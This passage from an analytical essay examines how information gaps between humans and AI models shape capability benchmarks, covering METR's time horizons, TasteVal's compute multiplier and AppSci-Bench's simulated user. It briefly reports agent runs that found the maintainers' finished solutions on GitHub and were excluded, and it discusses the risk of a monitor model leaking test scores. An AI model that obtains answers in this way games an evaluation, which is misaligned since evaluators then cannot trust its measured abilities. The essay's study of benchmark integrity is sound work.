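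METR recorded how long the repository's maintainers took to complete the tasks, then compared them with outside contractors and with GPT-4o, the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and o1 on the same work. Maintainers graded the contractors' and models' solutions as they would grade a colleague's. A solution scored 0 if it needed a fundamental rewrite, 0.25 if it needed minor changes before merging, 0.75 if it had only trivial faults, and 1 if it was ready to merge.

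Only four of the six tasks have a time for both groups:

| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Contractor's score | Ratio of times | Extra minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 min | 81 min | 1.0 | 16.2 | 76 |
| 8 | 20 min | 113 min | 0.25 | 5.7 | 93 |
| 9, second part (slight variant) | 5 min | 69 min | 1.0 | 13.8 | 64 |
| 11 | 5 min | 93 min | 0.75 | 18.6 | 88 |

In issue 1, a step that draws a graph had crashed because a file or folder did not exist. The report included the full error message. The contractor's fix was as good as the maintainer's but took 76 minutes longer. Since METR's contractors were skilled professionals, most of that difference probably comes from the contractor not knowing the repository.

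Apart from its title, Issue 8 consisted of one sentence, which said that the hierarchical bootstrapping (a way to estimate uncertainty by resampling the data) did not reweight runs. It left out which weights the rest of the analysis used and where the bootstrapping code was. A maintainer knew both, but the contractor had to work them out. After 113 minutes the contractor's result still needed changes, so that time understates how long an outsider would have taken to finish the job.

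Context also affected the grading. When different maintainers graded the same work, their scores correlated at 88 to 91%, while contractors' scores reached only 50 to 60%. Contractors took an average of eight minutes to grade a solution, compared with three and a half for maintainers. A study that hires outsiders to judge agents' work can therefore introduce an information gap in scoring, even if everyone who attempted the task had the same information.

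### Which human time predicts an agent's success

Issue 11 asked for simple comments in ten Python files. Maintainers needed less than five minutes, which made it the easiest task as measured by their times, but the models failed in about 30 attempts. Kwa and colleagues concluded that contractors' times, but not maintainers', predicted the models' results reasonably well.

The formula for the time horizon allows a rough check. Suppose each model's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon, the middle of the range that Kwa and colleagues report. That makes $\beta$ about 0.86. Together with the published horizons of 9, 29 and 39 minutes, it gives these average predictions for the four issues:

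| Model | Predicted from maintainers' times | Predicted from contractors' times | Actual average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56% | 13% | 0.09 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 76% | 28% | 0.36 |
| o1 | 80% | 33% | 0.43 |

Predictions based on the contractors' times come much closer to the actual scores for all three models. They don't match exactly, partly because the actual scores include partial credit and the predictions do not. The averages also obscure differences between tasks. Sonnet and o1 did well on the second part of issue 9, and o1 did well on issue 1, but no model scored anything on issue 8.

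This makes sense, because the agents were outsiders too. They had the repository and the issue but no memory of how the code had developed. The contractor's knowledge was closer to the agents' than the maintainer's was, although the contractor and the agents lacked different things. A manager who wants to replace a maintainer still has to use the maintainer's time as the baseline, since that is what the company pays for now.

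### What an outsider's hour is worth

If contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on every task, an agent with a one-hour horizon based on contractors' times would succeed half the time on tasks that take a maintainer about 3 to 12 minutes. If horizons doubled every 207 days, agents would need another 1.3 to 2.4 years to reach a one-hour horizon based on maintainers' times.

The first reason not to apply this conversion generally is that the sample is small. There are only four ratios, each comparing one maintainer's time with one contractor's, and their geometric mean is about 12. METR estimates that 80% of individual baseliners' times on its ordinary tasks fall within a factor of about three of the task's true length. If maintainers vary as much, the 95% range for the geometric mean is roughly 4 to 36. Chance differences between the people timed are therefore very unlikely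 to explain the gap, but its size is poorly known.

The conversion also assumes that familiarity saves a fixed proportion of the time. But the extra minutes outsiders took varied much less across the four issues than the ratios did, ranging from 64 to 93. This would happen if an outsider spent about 80 minutes getting to know the repository and then worked at nearly the maintainer's pace. In that case, a job that takes a contractor eight hours would take a maintainer about 6 hours 40 minutes, whereas the proportional conversion gives between 27 and 96 minutes.

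These four issues cannot show which assumption is better, because three of them took maintainers five minutes each and the contractor did not properly finish the only longer one. The most useful comparison would be on the first part of issue 9, which took a maintainer 235 minutes, but METR has no contractor's time for it.

Some evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from public repositories. Its annotators estimated how long each issue would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours with the code. Kwa and colleagues had their own baseliners, who were outsiders to the code, do six of these tasks. Four that the annotators had put at under 15 minutes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, a geometric mean of 33. The geometric midpoint of the annotators' range is about 4 minutes, so the outsiders took roughly eight times as long. On two tasks estimated at one to four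 hours, the outsiders averaged 132 minutes against a midpoint of 120.

This is weak evidence, since it compares measured times with estimates on very few tasks, but it supports the view that the gap shrinks as tasks get longer. Outsiders mostly have to learn the layout of a codebase only once, which takes up most of the time on a five-minute repair but a much smaller share of a day's work. Very long projects could be different if they depend on relationships or a history of decisions that nobody can learn quickly.

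If the gap between outsiders and people who know the code shrinks as tasks get longer, it can distort the trend in time horizons as well as their level. On SWE-bench Verified, with annotators' estimates used as task lengths, horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of less than one minute on SWE-bench Verified and more than six minutes on METR's tasks, while o1 had horizons of 51 minutes on SWE-bench Verified and 39 minutes on METR's tasks. Kwa and colleagues attribute part of the faster trend to the annotators' estimates, which assumed an engineer who knew the code and so were too short for the easiest tasks. This lowered the older models' horizons and made later progress look greater than it was.

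The gap between outsiders and people who know the code should be smaller on METR's timed tasks because they need less context than the internal repository issues. The 5-to-18-fold range comes from work that depended on knowing a particular repository, and nobody has shown that anyone has a comparable advantage on a self-contained task about data formats.

### Giving agents the missing context

If agents behave like outsiders because they lack context, supplying it might make them more like insiders. Samuel Albanie predicted this in a comment on the time horizon study. Albanie expected horizons to rise sharply above METR's trend and then more smoothly, because of a "context overhang", or useful information that agents could read but nobody gives them.

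Albanie's argument starts from the contractors and takes a tenfold difference as a rough measure of the value of onboarding. Albanie points out that agents start work without most of what a new employee gradually picks up, including chat threads, emails, meeting transcripts, future plans, records of earlier sessions on the same server, and the code of every library the project uses. Organisations keep much of this in forms meant for people, and sharing it with an agent creates security problems. Albanie expected companies to overcome both obstacles because the economic benefit would be large. A model reads far faster than a person, so with 10,000 emails and 100,000 chat threads to draw on, it might eventually know a project better than any employee does.

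Albanie also asked *Will METR's "50%-task-completion time horizon" SotA double in under 7 months?* on Manifold, a play-money prediction market. The starting point was 40 minutes, the value of METR's trend line when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out on 24 February 2025. The question would resolve yes if a model with a horizon of at least 80 minutes became public within 212 days. OpenAI released o3 less than two months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the question resolved yes based on METR's measurement of o3.

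This confirmed that progress was fast, but it hardly supports the explanation. METR tested o3 on the same kind of self-contained tasks as before, without anyone's emails or chat threads, so extra context cannot have caused the rise. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already above the trend line on the starting date, which made the target easier to reach. A proper test would give the same agent the same issues with and without a project's internal records, and compare its results with the times of maintainers and contractors. Albanie asked for a related study that would measure people's onboarding time separately from their time on the task.

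### Eighteen issues with public context

In August 2025, METR's *Research Update* described a study that nearly removed the information gap in another way, by choosing projects with little private context. It used 18 issues from open-source repositories, 15 from the JavaScript library stdlib-js and 3 from the Python testing tool hypothesis. The maintainers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each issue, averaging 1.3 hours.

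METR considered whether the issue descriptions were too brief or relied on conversations the agent could not see, and concluded that they were sufficient. The developers of these projects communicate in public, the repositories are well organised and documented, and METR's staff read all 18 issues without finding any that needed private knowledge. One issue, for instance, asked for a function that cuts up text without splitting an emoji, named its three arguments and linked to related code. METR also set up a working development environment for each issue, as a maintainer would have had. The conclusion that the descriptions were sufficient rests on reviewers' judgement, and METR did not test it by having an outside contractor try the issues.

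An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet then attempted the work without seeing the tests the maintainers had written for their own solutions. It passed all of an issue's tests in 38% of attempts, plus or minus 19 percentage points. METR excluded several runs in which the agent found the maintainers' finished solution on GitHub, an advantage the maintainers never had.

The 38% would be surprisingly high if the ratio from METR's internal repository applied here. With this model's original horizon of 56 minutes and the same $\beta$ as above, the formula predicts success on about 43% of tasks that take 1.3 hours. If an outsider needed 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers, the prediction would fall to between 16% and 6%, below the range of uncertainty around the actual result. On these issues, the maintainers' times predicted the agent's test results quite well. Good documentation may have made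 up for the agent's lack of experience, or the fixed time needed to get to know the code may matter less on tasks of this length.

The agent looks much worse by the standard METR had used on its internal issues, where maintainers judged whether they could merge the work. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the agent's solutions by hand and found none ready to merge. Four had passed the tests, but all four had inadequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three had problems with formatting or similar conventions. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each solution that had passed, and an average of 42 minutes each for all 15.

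Some of these faults could reflect missing context, since the standards of a large project are partly habits that contributors learn from reviews. But the agent could read thousands of examples of acceptable work in the repositories. METR suggests that project-specific instructions with good examples might close some of the gap. If they did, a lack of usable information would be a large part of the explanation. If the agent still left out documentation even when told to write it, the cause would be something other than missing information.

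### How METR now reads its horizons

Based on the contractor experiment, METR now advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that a new employee or freelance contractor with little or no context could finish in two hours. An experienced person who already knew the project might take much less time, so an agent with an eight-hour horizon cannot necessarily do what an established professional does in a working day.

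According to the same guidance, the task lengths probably overestimate how long experts take, because professionals have more context in their normal jobs. Kwa and colleagues, however, suspect that the lengths of long tasks are underestimates, because METR drops failed attempts. Both can be true if the lengths are too long for an insider but too short for a typical outsider. Skill also affects the lengths. METR's baseliners are probably better than the average software engineer, but METR believes that top engineers, such as those at AI laboratories, would be faster still.

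It is becoming difficult to time people on longer tasks. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* notes that most work that takes people 16 hours or more is not fully self-contained, and mentions AI judges of difficulty as one possible replacement for human baselines. Researchers can also estimate how long a task takes, but METR found that 80% of its researchers' estimates fell within a factor of four of the true length, which is slightly less accurate than timing a single person. An estimator also has to assume who is doing the work, and the SWE-bench annotators' estimates show that the answer depends heavily on whether that person already knows the code.

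METR extended its tasks in November 2026 with Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new tasks include more open-ended work and some that would take people far longer to finish. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored them found none useful. The researchers knew which evaluations METR already had and which it needed. Asking outside experts to design evaluations from the same brief would help show how much of the models' failure came from poor judgement and how much from lacking this inside knowledge.

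## TasteVal: paid preparation and a shared channel for questions

METR kept few records of how the RE-Bench experts worked. Jaffe and Sherburn published much more about the people in TasteVal, their October 2026 benchmark. They report how long the experts prepared, how many questions people and models asked, and how often each group submitted an experiment without a necessary detail.

AI researchers use "research taste" to mean the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. TasteVal measures only the last two, because Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems themselves. Their eight tasks include selecting training data, fine-tuning language models and making a model resist adversarial prompts. They tested 24 human experts and 20 models released between 2023 and 2026, allowing 40 GPU hours and 120 hours of wall-clock time for each attempt.

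### One coding agent for everyone

RE-Bench participants need both good ideas and the skill to program them. In TasteVal, the participant (the "Researcher") only describes experiments in words, and a coding agent called the Coder programs and runs them. The Coder is always Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Jaffe and Sherburn do not tell the Coder whether a person or a model wrote the descriptions, so it has little opportunity to favour either, although it might guess from the writing style.

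TasteVal's tasks are secret so that solutions stay out of training data, but the instructions for one unused task are public. In that task, the Researcher must choose 500 million tokens of training text from about 5 billion tokens of raw web pages in nine languages. The pages are full of menus, cookie notices and spam, and there is more than a hundred times as much Chinese as Zulu. A fixed script trains a small language model on the selection. The score is the model's average prediction error across the nine languages, so Zulu counts as much as Chinese.

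In the sample exchange for this task, the Researcher first asks for a selection with no filtering. Each language gets an equal share of about 55.5 million tokens, and the Coder repeats the Zulu and Basque text until it fills their shares. The Coder writes the code, trains the model and reports the error for each language. The Researcher then decides what to change.

Both human and AI Researchers see the instructions, the training and validation data, the reports, and live charts of each experiment's progress. They can also use the web, but they never see the Coder's code or the test data that determine the final score. The Coder sees all of this but may not interpret results or suggest what to try next. One AI monitor checks every description before the Coder receives it, and another checks every report before the Researcher receives it.

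The compute budget counts only the time when the GPU is busy, so thinking and reading don't use any of it. No human attempt reached the 120-hour limit, and only 1.3% of model attempts did.

### How the compute multiplier works

Since GPU time is the scarce resource, Jaffe and Sherburn measure how efficiently each side uses it. The compute multiplier is the compute that the expert baseline needed to reach a given score, divided by the compute that the model needed to reach the same score:

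$$\text{compute multiplier} = \frac{G_H(s)}{G_M(s)}$$

Here $G_H$ and $G_M$ are the GPU hours of the human and the model, and $s$ is the lower of their two final scores. The side with the lower final score counts as having used its whole budget, while the other counts as having used only the hours it took to first reach $s$.

In the paper's example, the expert finishes with a score of 1 after 40 hours, and the model first reaches 1 after 20 hours. The multiplier is 40/20 = 2, so the model reached the expert's result with half the compute. If the model had finished at 0.6 and the expert had first reached 0.6 after 10 hours, the multiplier would have been 10/40, or 0.25.

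This rule makes single comparisons sensitive to small differences in score. Suppose an expert and a model both make their last improvement, a large one, after 20 hours. The expert finishes at 1.01 and the model at 1.00, which gives a multiplier of 20/40, or 0.5. A slightly less well-informed expert might have finished at 0.99, which would put the model ahead and make the multiplier 40/20, or 2, four times as high. Averaging over runs and tasks reduces this sensitivity, but a modest information advantage could still have a large effect on the measure.

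Opus 5.5, the best model, has a compute multiplier of 2.30 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it needed less than half the compute of the expert baseline. Its lead in final quality is much smaller. It scored 1.14 on a scale where a deliberately naive solution scores 0 and the expert baseline scores 1. Fable 5.1 (1.72), GPT-6 Astra (1.60) and Opus 5.0 (1.29) also have multipliers above 1, but their intervals all include 1, so any of them might be level with the experts or behind them.

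GPT-4, from 2023, has a multiplier of 0.03. Since December 2025, the multiplier for the leading models has doubled about every three months. These figures are for tasks with a clear score, and models do much worse when they have to invent a method. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, found that models achieved at most 15% of the gain from a human-designed training technique they had never seen.

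### The best expert and the average run

An average of three experts attempted each task, and only the best attempt counts as the human baseline. Each model's average includes all six of its attempts per task.

Suppose three experts score 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2 on a task, and a model averages 1.0 over six attempts. The model scores above two of the experts and above the expert average, but below the best expert. A multiplier against the average expert would therefore be higher than the published figure. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks evaluators to justify a human figure that is neither an average nor the same statistic as the model's. A laboratory that could assign its best specialist to each problem might well prefer the stricter comparison with the best expert.

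The baseline is stricter still in the detailed calculation. For each score, Jaffe and Sherburn use the least compute that any expert needed to reach it. If one expert reached a moderate score with little compute and another reached the highest final score, the baseline combines the first expert's early results with the second expert's later ones.

Some experts prepared four times as long as others, and some had probably worked on problems closer to the tasks before. If preparation and familiarity helped, choosing the best attempt on each task will also tend to select experts who had more of both, which affects what the human side knows.

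Opus 5.5's lead is therefore hard to attribute to a weak human baseline. Hidden disadvantages could explain the whole lead only if they made the best experts use 2.3 times as much compute as they otherwise needed. At the bottom of the interval, however, 15% more compute would be enough.

### Four to sixteen hours of reading

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited people with research experience directly related to their tasks, who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Before the attempt, they paid each person to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field and to write a short literature review. Their stated aim was to strengthen the human baseline.

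During this stage, the experts saw only a high-level summary of the problem. For the multilingual task, an expert might have prepared by reading papers on filtering web text and balancing languages, but could not have planned for the limit of 500 million tokens or the tiny amount of Zulu text unless the summary mentioned them.

The reading added the equivalent of 6% to 24% of the median human attempt, which took 67 hours. At the $119 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn use for salaries, this preparation would have cost between $476 and $1,904 per person, while a complete attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average.

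The paid reading arguably restores parity. Even a specialist has read only some of the literature that a model sees in training, so the reading is the kind of accommodation Firestone describes. The experts also read without knowing the exact task, whereas a model that searched the web during its attempt could look for papers on that task.

On a stricter view, parity requires the same materials and the same time for both sides, and the reading in TasteVal breaks it in the humans' favour. The experts had a separate stage, outside the 120 hours, to think about the problem area, and the models did not. The experts also arrived with notes they had prepared for the purpose.

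The difference in time mattered less than it appears to. The median model attempt lasted 48 of the 120 hours allowed, so a typical model could have spent two days reading before its first experiment and still had time for the same work, but nobody told it to do so.

An experiment with Opus 5.0 suggests that such an instruction might have helped. Jaffe and Sherburn modified the scaffold so that the model could not sit idle during an experiment until it had generated 200,000 tokens. The model then searched the literature much more widely and often wrote down numerical predictions before seeing the results. Its compute efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38, but the interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the true effect may be zero. The wider reading was also only one of several changes in the model's behaviour.

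The benefit of the experts' reading is unknown because all of them did it. Measuring it would take a second group of experts who started without the review. An easier test would be to give the models the experts' reviews, which already exist. Any improvement would show that the reviews contained something the models had neither learned in training nor found on the web.

The preparation probably made the information that experts and models could use more equal, even though it made their formal conditions less equal. It cannot explain why Opus 5.5 came out ahead, since it helped the experts. If reading had reduced the experts' compute use by a fifth, then without it every model's multiplier would be a quarter higher, and Opus 5.5's would be about 2.9. As with METR's time horizons, a uniform change would not affect the doubling time.

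### No AI advice for the experts

The experts were not allowed to use AI to design experiments or interpret the results, whereas RE-Bench's baseliners could consult ChatGPT. The rule does not mention the literature review, so an expert might have used a chatbot to find papers.

The ban on experts using AI suits a comparison of raw skill better than a decision about whether to replace a contractor, who could normally use AI. The result shows that Opus 5.5 uses compute more efficiently than experts who choose their experiments without AI. An expert who discussed each experiment with Opus 5.5 might do better than either alone, but TasteVal did not test this.

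Both sides still relied on AI for the programming, so experts who had good ideas but wrote code slowly were not at a disadvantage, and nobody spent time learning an unfamiliar library.

### How the question channel works

The Coder can take hours to build and run an experiment, and for long stretches nothing new appears on the charts. A Researcher who cannot see the Coder's work cannot tell whether a step is slow or stuck, and can only wait or cancel. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore added the Liaison, a separate copy of Opus 4.8 that answers questions about what the Coder is doing.

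1. The Researcher writes a question of up to 8,192 characters. People and models use the same mechanism and can ask at any time, one question at a time.
2. The system takes a snapshot of the Coder's activity. This includes the current experiment, its starting time, the GPU hours used so far, how busy the GPU is, and how long ago the Coder last did anything. The snapshot also contains the Coder's transcript since it took on the experiment, with the oldest part removed if it is too long.
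3. The Liaison reads the snapshot and the task description and writes an answer. It has no tools, no memory of earlier questions and no means of contacting the Coder.
4. The Researcher gets the answer, typically within about 15 seconds, and the Coder carries on undisturbed.

The Liaison may discuss progress, errors, obstacles and timing. Its instructions forbid it to reveal test scores, credentials, code or research advice. On the multilingual task, for example, it could tell a Researcher that the Coder was still filtering the Korean text, but not that the filter looked too strict.

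These answers therefore clarify how the environment is behaving, and the rules exclude hints. They are also narrower than the answers a member of staff might give a baseliner, because the Liaison has the same task description as the Researcher and cannot settle what the designers meant by an ambiguous sentence. The simulated customer in AppSci-Bench, by contrast, has information about requirements that the participant has to discover.

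The weak point is the Liaison, which reads a transcript containing the Coder's code and possibly its test scores. Software removes test scores from the data that the server sends to the Researcher, and a monitor checks the reports for them, but whether the Liaison leaks anything depends on a model following its instructions. Each question gives it another chance to make a mistake, and people asked far more often, so any leak was more likely to have helped a human.

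Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether hiding the code put models at a disadvantage. They had Opus 4.8 do all eight tasks by itself, writing the code and reading its own logs. Its multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 when it worked through the Coder. The ratio between the two has an interval from 0.69 to 1.67, so a moderate effect in either direction remains possible. They ran this test only on a model. People who are used to inspecting their own code might lose more from not seeing it, which could be one reason they asked so many questions.

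### Equal access and unequal use

Human experts used the channel in all 24 of their attempts, asking a median of 28 questions per attempt. Of the model attempts, 69% included at least one question, and those attempts had a median of 4.

Some of the models that asked no questions probably had no way to ask. GPT-4 and GPT-4o ran in a simplified scaffold where they only wrote the next experiment. They account for about a tenth of all model attempts, and so for up to a third of the model attempts with no questions. Even among attempts that used the channel, the typical person asked seven times as many questions as the typical model.

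People also had more occasions to ask. The best human attempts proposed about 49 experiments each, while the four leading models proposed between 22 and 25, which accounts for a factor of about two. Much of the remaining difference may come from how people and models wait for results. The models have a tool that suspends them until an experiment finishes, so waiting takes no effort, whereas a person who has set aside the afternoon wants to know whether to stay at the desk.

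People usually changed one thing at a time and cancelled an average of 5.38 experiments in each of the best attempts, while the leading models cancelled between 0.14 and 1.55 on average. Fable 5.1 tended to combine several training runs in one experiment and rarely stopped it except to fix a bug, so it probably had little reason to ask how an experiment was going.

The clearest way an answer could improve the result is by prompting the Researcher to cancel a job. If the Liaison reports that a job will take six hours when the Researcher had expected one, cancelling it saves GPU time, which is what the compute multiplier measures.

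The counts alone cannot show that this happened. Every person asked questions, in the weaker attempts as well as the best ones, so there is no comparison group of people who did not ask. Comparing the models that asked with those that did not would also be misleading, because a Researcher asks more when something has gone wrong. Forty questions in one attempt may reflect a difficult week, while a single timely answer could have saved several hours in another. Many of the answers may only have provided reassurance.

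Jaffe and Sherburn could measure the Liaison's effect by switching it off for a random half of the attempts. Another 48 attempts by Opus 5.5 would cost less than $14,000, at $282 each. Another 24 human attempts would cost about $219,000, at the average of $9,123 each, and would require new people.

### Learning what to write down

People had to get used to the system in a way that the leading models did not. The monitor checks each description before the Coder sees it and rejects any that would force the Coder to make research decisions, that dictate the details of the code, or that would reveal test data if carried out. The Researcher receives the monitor's reasons and can try again.

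| Researcher | Proposed per attempt | Rejected per attempt | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human attempts | 48.75 | 5.62 | 11.5% |
| Opus 5.5 | 23.62 | 0.52 | 2.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25.30 | 0.60 | 2.4% |
| Opus 5.0 | 22.44 | 0.38 | 1.7% |
| Fable 5.1 | 23.88 | 0.29 | 1.2% |
| GPT-4 | 84.83 | 15.69 | 18.5% |

People proposed about twice as many experiments per attempt as the models did, so the rejection counts per attempt overstate the difference. Per proposal, the monitor still rejected the best experts' descriptions roughly five to ten times as often as the leading models'.

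Three-quarters of the human rejections were for missing detail. Another 10% were accidental submissions of unfinished descriptions, and 9% were for specifying too much about the code. An expert can ask a colleague to "try a higher learning rate" and expect a sensible choice, but the Coder must not make that choice, so the expert has to state the number. The leading models rarely left out such details. They may have had an advantage because the Coder and the monitor are also language models, and three of the four leading models come from the company that developed both. But GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI developed, had nearly as few rejections as Opus 5.5, so a shared developer does not seem to have mattered much.

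Across all human attempts, the share of proposals that the monitor rejected was 69% lower in the last 10 GPU hours than in the first 10. Most of this drop probably reflects people learning how much they needed to tell the Coder. Some of it may be because late experiments are often variations on earlier ones, so the expert can reuse a description that has already passed.

Rejections used no GPU time, so they had no direct effect on the compute multiplier, and Jaffe and Sherburn do not regard them as clear evidence that the setup held the experts back. Indirect effects are harder to rule out. An expert who has to rewrite a description loses time and perhaps patience, and may prefer simpler experiments because they are easier to describe in full. A practice task before the attempt would remove most of the experts' unfamiliarity with the Coder. It would also help to separate this kind of preparation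 from reading papers, which teaches an expert about the field but not how to instruct the Coder.

### Taking away the scoring method

TasteVal's clearest evidence about the value of information comes from a test in which Jaffe and Sherburn gave the models less of it. Normally, a Researcher knows how the scoring works and sees a validation score after each submission. This score closely predicts the test score because the validation and test data come from the same source. Real research seldom provides such a reliable measure of progress, so researchers often have to devise their own.

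For four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn wrote versions without the validation data, the validation scores or the scoring method. The new instructions mentioned a hidden score but did not explain how the system calculated it. Two models attempted each version six times.

| Model | Multiplier with scoring information | Multiplier without it | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.0 | 1.12 (0.64–1.85) | 0.54 (0.23–1.34) | 49% (19–104%) |
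| Opus 4.5 | 0.14 (0.06–0.28) | 0.057 (0.021–0.16) | 40% (13–110%) |

On the central estimates, each model lost at least half of its compute efficiency. For Opus 5.0, that loss equals about three months of progress at the recent rate and moves the model from slightly ahead of the experts to well behind them. The brackets give 95% intervals, and both intervals in the last column extend just past 100%, so with only four tasks the data don't quite rule out that the missing information made no difference. But it would be surprising if knowing the goal didn't help, and both models' efficiency fell by similar amounts.

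The experts never attempted the versions without scoring information. The figures for these versions therefore compare a model that could not see its score with people who could, and Jaffe and Sherburn describe them as a lower bound on how the models would compare with experts under the same conditions. If losing the score had also doubled the compute the experts needed, Opus 5.0's figure would return to roughly 1.1. If the experts' compute had increased by less than that, the figure would be between 0.54 and 1.1, and if it had increased by more, the model would be further ahead than on the ordinary tasks.

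Either outcome is plausible. In the strongest human attempts, participants first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. People who habitually make such checks might be good at building a trustworthy measure of their own, but they would have to do so without the validation score they used for those checks.

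When the score was missing, both models assembled their own test data in almost every attempt. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of the training data, and the results often predicted the hidden score poorly. Opus 5.0 often guessed what the hidden data looked like and searched for similar public datasets. An expert who had just spent up to 16 hours reading about the field might already have known which datasets to choose, so the paid preparation could have helped more on these versions than on the ordinary tasks.

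## AppSci-Bench and PaperBench: answers given live or written in advance

Unlike TasteVal's Liaison, the simulated business user in AppSci-Bench (Srivastava and colleagues) answers questions about the task itself while participants work. The designers of OpenAI's PaperBench (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) consulted research paper authors in advance and gave every participant the same written clarifications.

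### What the business user knows

AppSci-Bench tests how well a model can build an AI agent for a company. Its seven tasks include flagging suspicious supplier invoices, checking contracts against company policy and rebooking airline passengers. The model interviews the user, explores a copy of the company's systems, and then writes and submits an agent. The benchmark runs that agent on cases the model has never seen.

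The user is a language model with access to the task's policy documents, tool specifications and success criteria, and it gives details only when asked. On the invoice task, the builder isn't given the rule for deciding which invoices to flag, and the sample data contain no examples of several kinds of fault, so a builder who doesn't ask is unlikely to discover them. On another task, an agent has to answer managers' questions from a customer database. The builder can see how the tables are related but must ask how the company defines a time window or breaks a tie.

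Such answers are clarifications because they specify what the task requires. But a user who knows the success criteria could easily reveal too much. Srivastava and colleagues kept the user's documents out of the builder's workspace and scanned the runs for leaked material. Human readers judged all 348 hits from the scan to be false alarms.

People and models question the same simulated user, but they get different answers because the user responds to what each of them asks. For every task, the benchmark lists the points a builder needs to learn. People obtained 83% of these points on average, while the best model, Opus 5, obtained 65% and Opus 4.8 obtained 59%.

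The number of questions is a poor guide to how much a participant learned. One person talked to the user about the invoices for 26 turns and another for 5, yet both learned 92% of the required points and built agents that scored 0.99. The timing of questions may matter more. People kept going back to the user as they built, while the models tended to ask first and build afterwards. Someone who discovers halfway through building that two rules conflict has to go back to the user to find out which one applies.

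### Two people per task

Two people attempted each task independently, and neither had written it. They had a soft limit of four hours and could use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Opus 4.8. They could check that their finished agent would connect to the scoring system, but could not open the benchmark's repository because it might have revealed test data.

Srivastava and colleagues compare these people with Opus 4.8, which they ran in their own scaffold. The model had up to three hours but typically finished in about 13 minutes. Its scores are averages of three builds.

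| Task | Two people's scores | Required points they learned | Opus 4.8's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier invoices | 0.99, 0.99 | 92%, 92% | 0.72 |
| Records of customer calls | 0.46, 0.74 | 33%, 60% | 0.64 |
| Contract review | 0.43, 0.66 | 100%, 100% | 0.35 |
| Slides | 0.43, 0.64 | 88%, 88% | 0.70 |
| Airline bookings | 0.56, 0.68 | 90%, 100% | 0.61 |
| Customer database | 0.51, 0.70 | 100%, no usable record | 0.65 |
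| Banking support | 0.09, 0.21 | 46%, 92% | 0.09 |

People averaged 0.58 over the seven tasks and Opus 4.8 averaged 0.54. If these tasks are a fair sample of this kind of work, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 0.10 in the model's favour to 0.18 in people's favour, so the baseline cannot show which is better overall.

This evidence supports even less about any single task. The two people's scores differ by 0.12 to 0.28 on every task except invoices, and the model's score falls between them on three tasks. Two attempts show that a person can reach at least the higher score, but they are too few to show what a typical applied scientist would achieve. The model scored below both people on contract review, but a third person might well have scored below the model.

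The evidence about questioning is stronger because it draws on all the tasks. In 10 of the 13 human attempts with a usable record, the person learned at least 88% of the required points. On the three tasks where the two people learned different amounts, the one who learned more scored higher. But information explains only part of the variation in scores. The two people who made slides learned equal shares of the required points, but their scores differed by 0.21.

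The AI assistance complicates the comparison. People had help from Opus 4.8, the same model they were competing against, and used it in Claude Code, which seems to suit it better than the researchers' scaffold. Working alone, Opus 4.8 scored 43% to 49% in Claude Code but only 35% to 40% in the researchers' scaffold on the benchmark's stricter main measure, which takes the lowest score among three builds on each test case. Some of the people's small lead may therefore come from Claude Code. Some of their questions may also have come from the assistant. The newer Opus 5 averaged 0.58 in the researchers' scaffold on the ordinary measure, level with the people.

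### The same tasks with everything written down

Srivastava and colleagues also removed the user and put the full specification into the task description. They did this for two models, with and without a stage in which the builder writes its own tests and uses them to improve its agent. The scores use the stricter measure.

| Model | Self-testing stage | With a user to question | With a written specification | Gain in points |
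|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | On | 44.7% | 62.5% | 17.8 |
| Opus 5 | Off | 55.6% | 62.5% | 6.9 |
| Opus 4.8 | On | 34.8% | 41.6% | 6.8 |
| Opus 4.8 | Off | 39.9% | 59.7% | 19.8 |

Scores were higher with the written specification in all four comparisons, but the size of the gains is unreliable. Each score comes from only three builds per task, nobody tested the differences for significance, and a single task can change the total substantially. When Opus 5 could question a user, it scored 97% on invoices without the self-testing stage and 26% with it, mainly because two builds returned their answers in the wrong format. That task accounts for about 10 of the 11 points between Opus 5's two scores in the third column.

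The researchers audited 292 builds for the exact names of the fields that the finished agent has to read and return, and found 54 failures. Better questioning could have fixed only the 19 in which the builder never obtained the names. In another 29, the builder had the names in its own instructions but left them out when it delegated the programming to a second model. In the remaining 6, the builder passed the names on and the code was still wrong.

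Some of the information needed to label the test cases was probably unavailable to anyone. An AI judge found that the correct label followed from the written policy for 59 of 60 invoices, 34 of 50 customer calls and only 28 of 50 contracts. The judge may have made mistakes, but this result would help to explain why the two people on the contract task scored only 0.43 and 0.66 despite learning every required point.

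No human participant received the written specification, so how much it would have helped them is unknown. The participants had already obtained most of the required points by asking, so they may have had less to gain from it than the models. If so, the written version would have been more favourable to the models than the live one.

### Clarifications from the papers' authors

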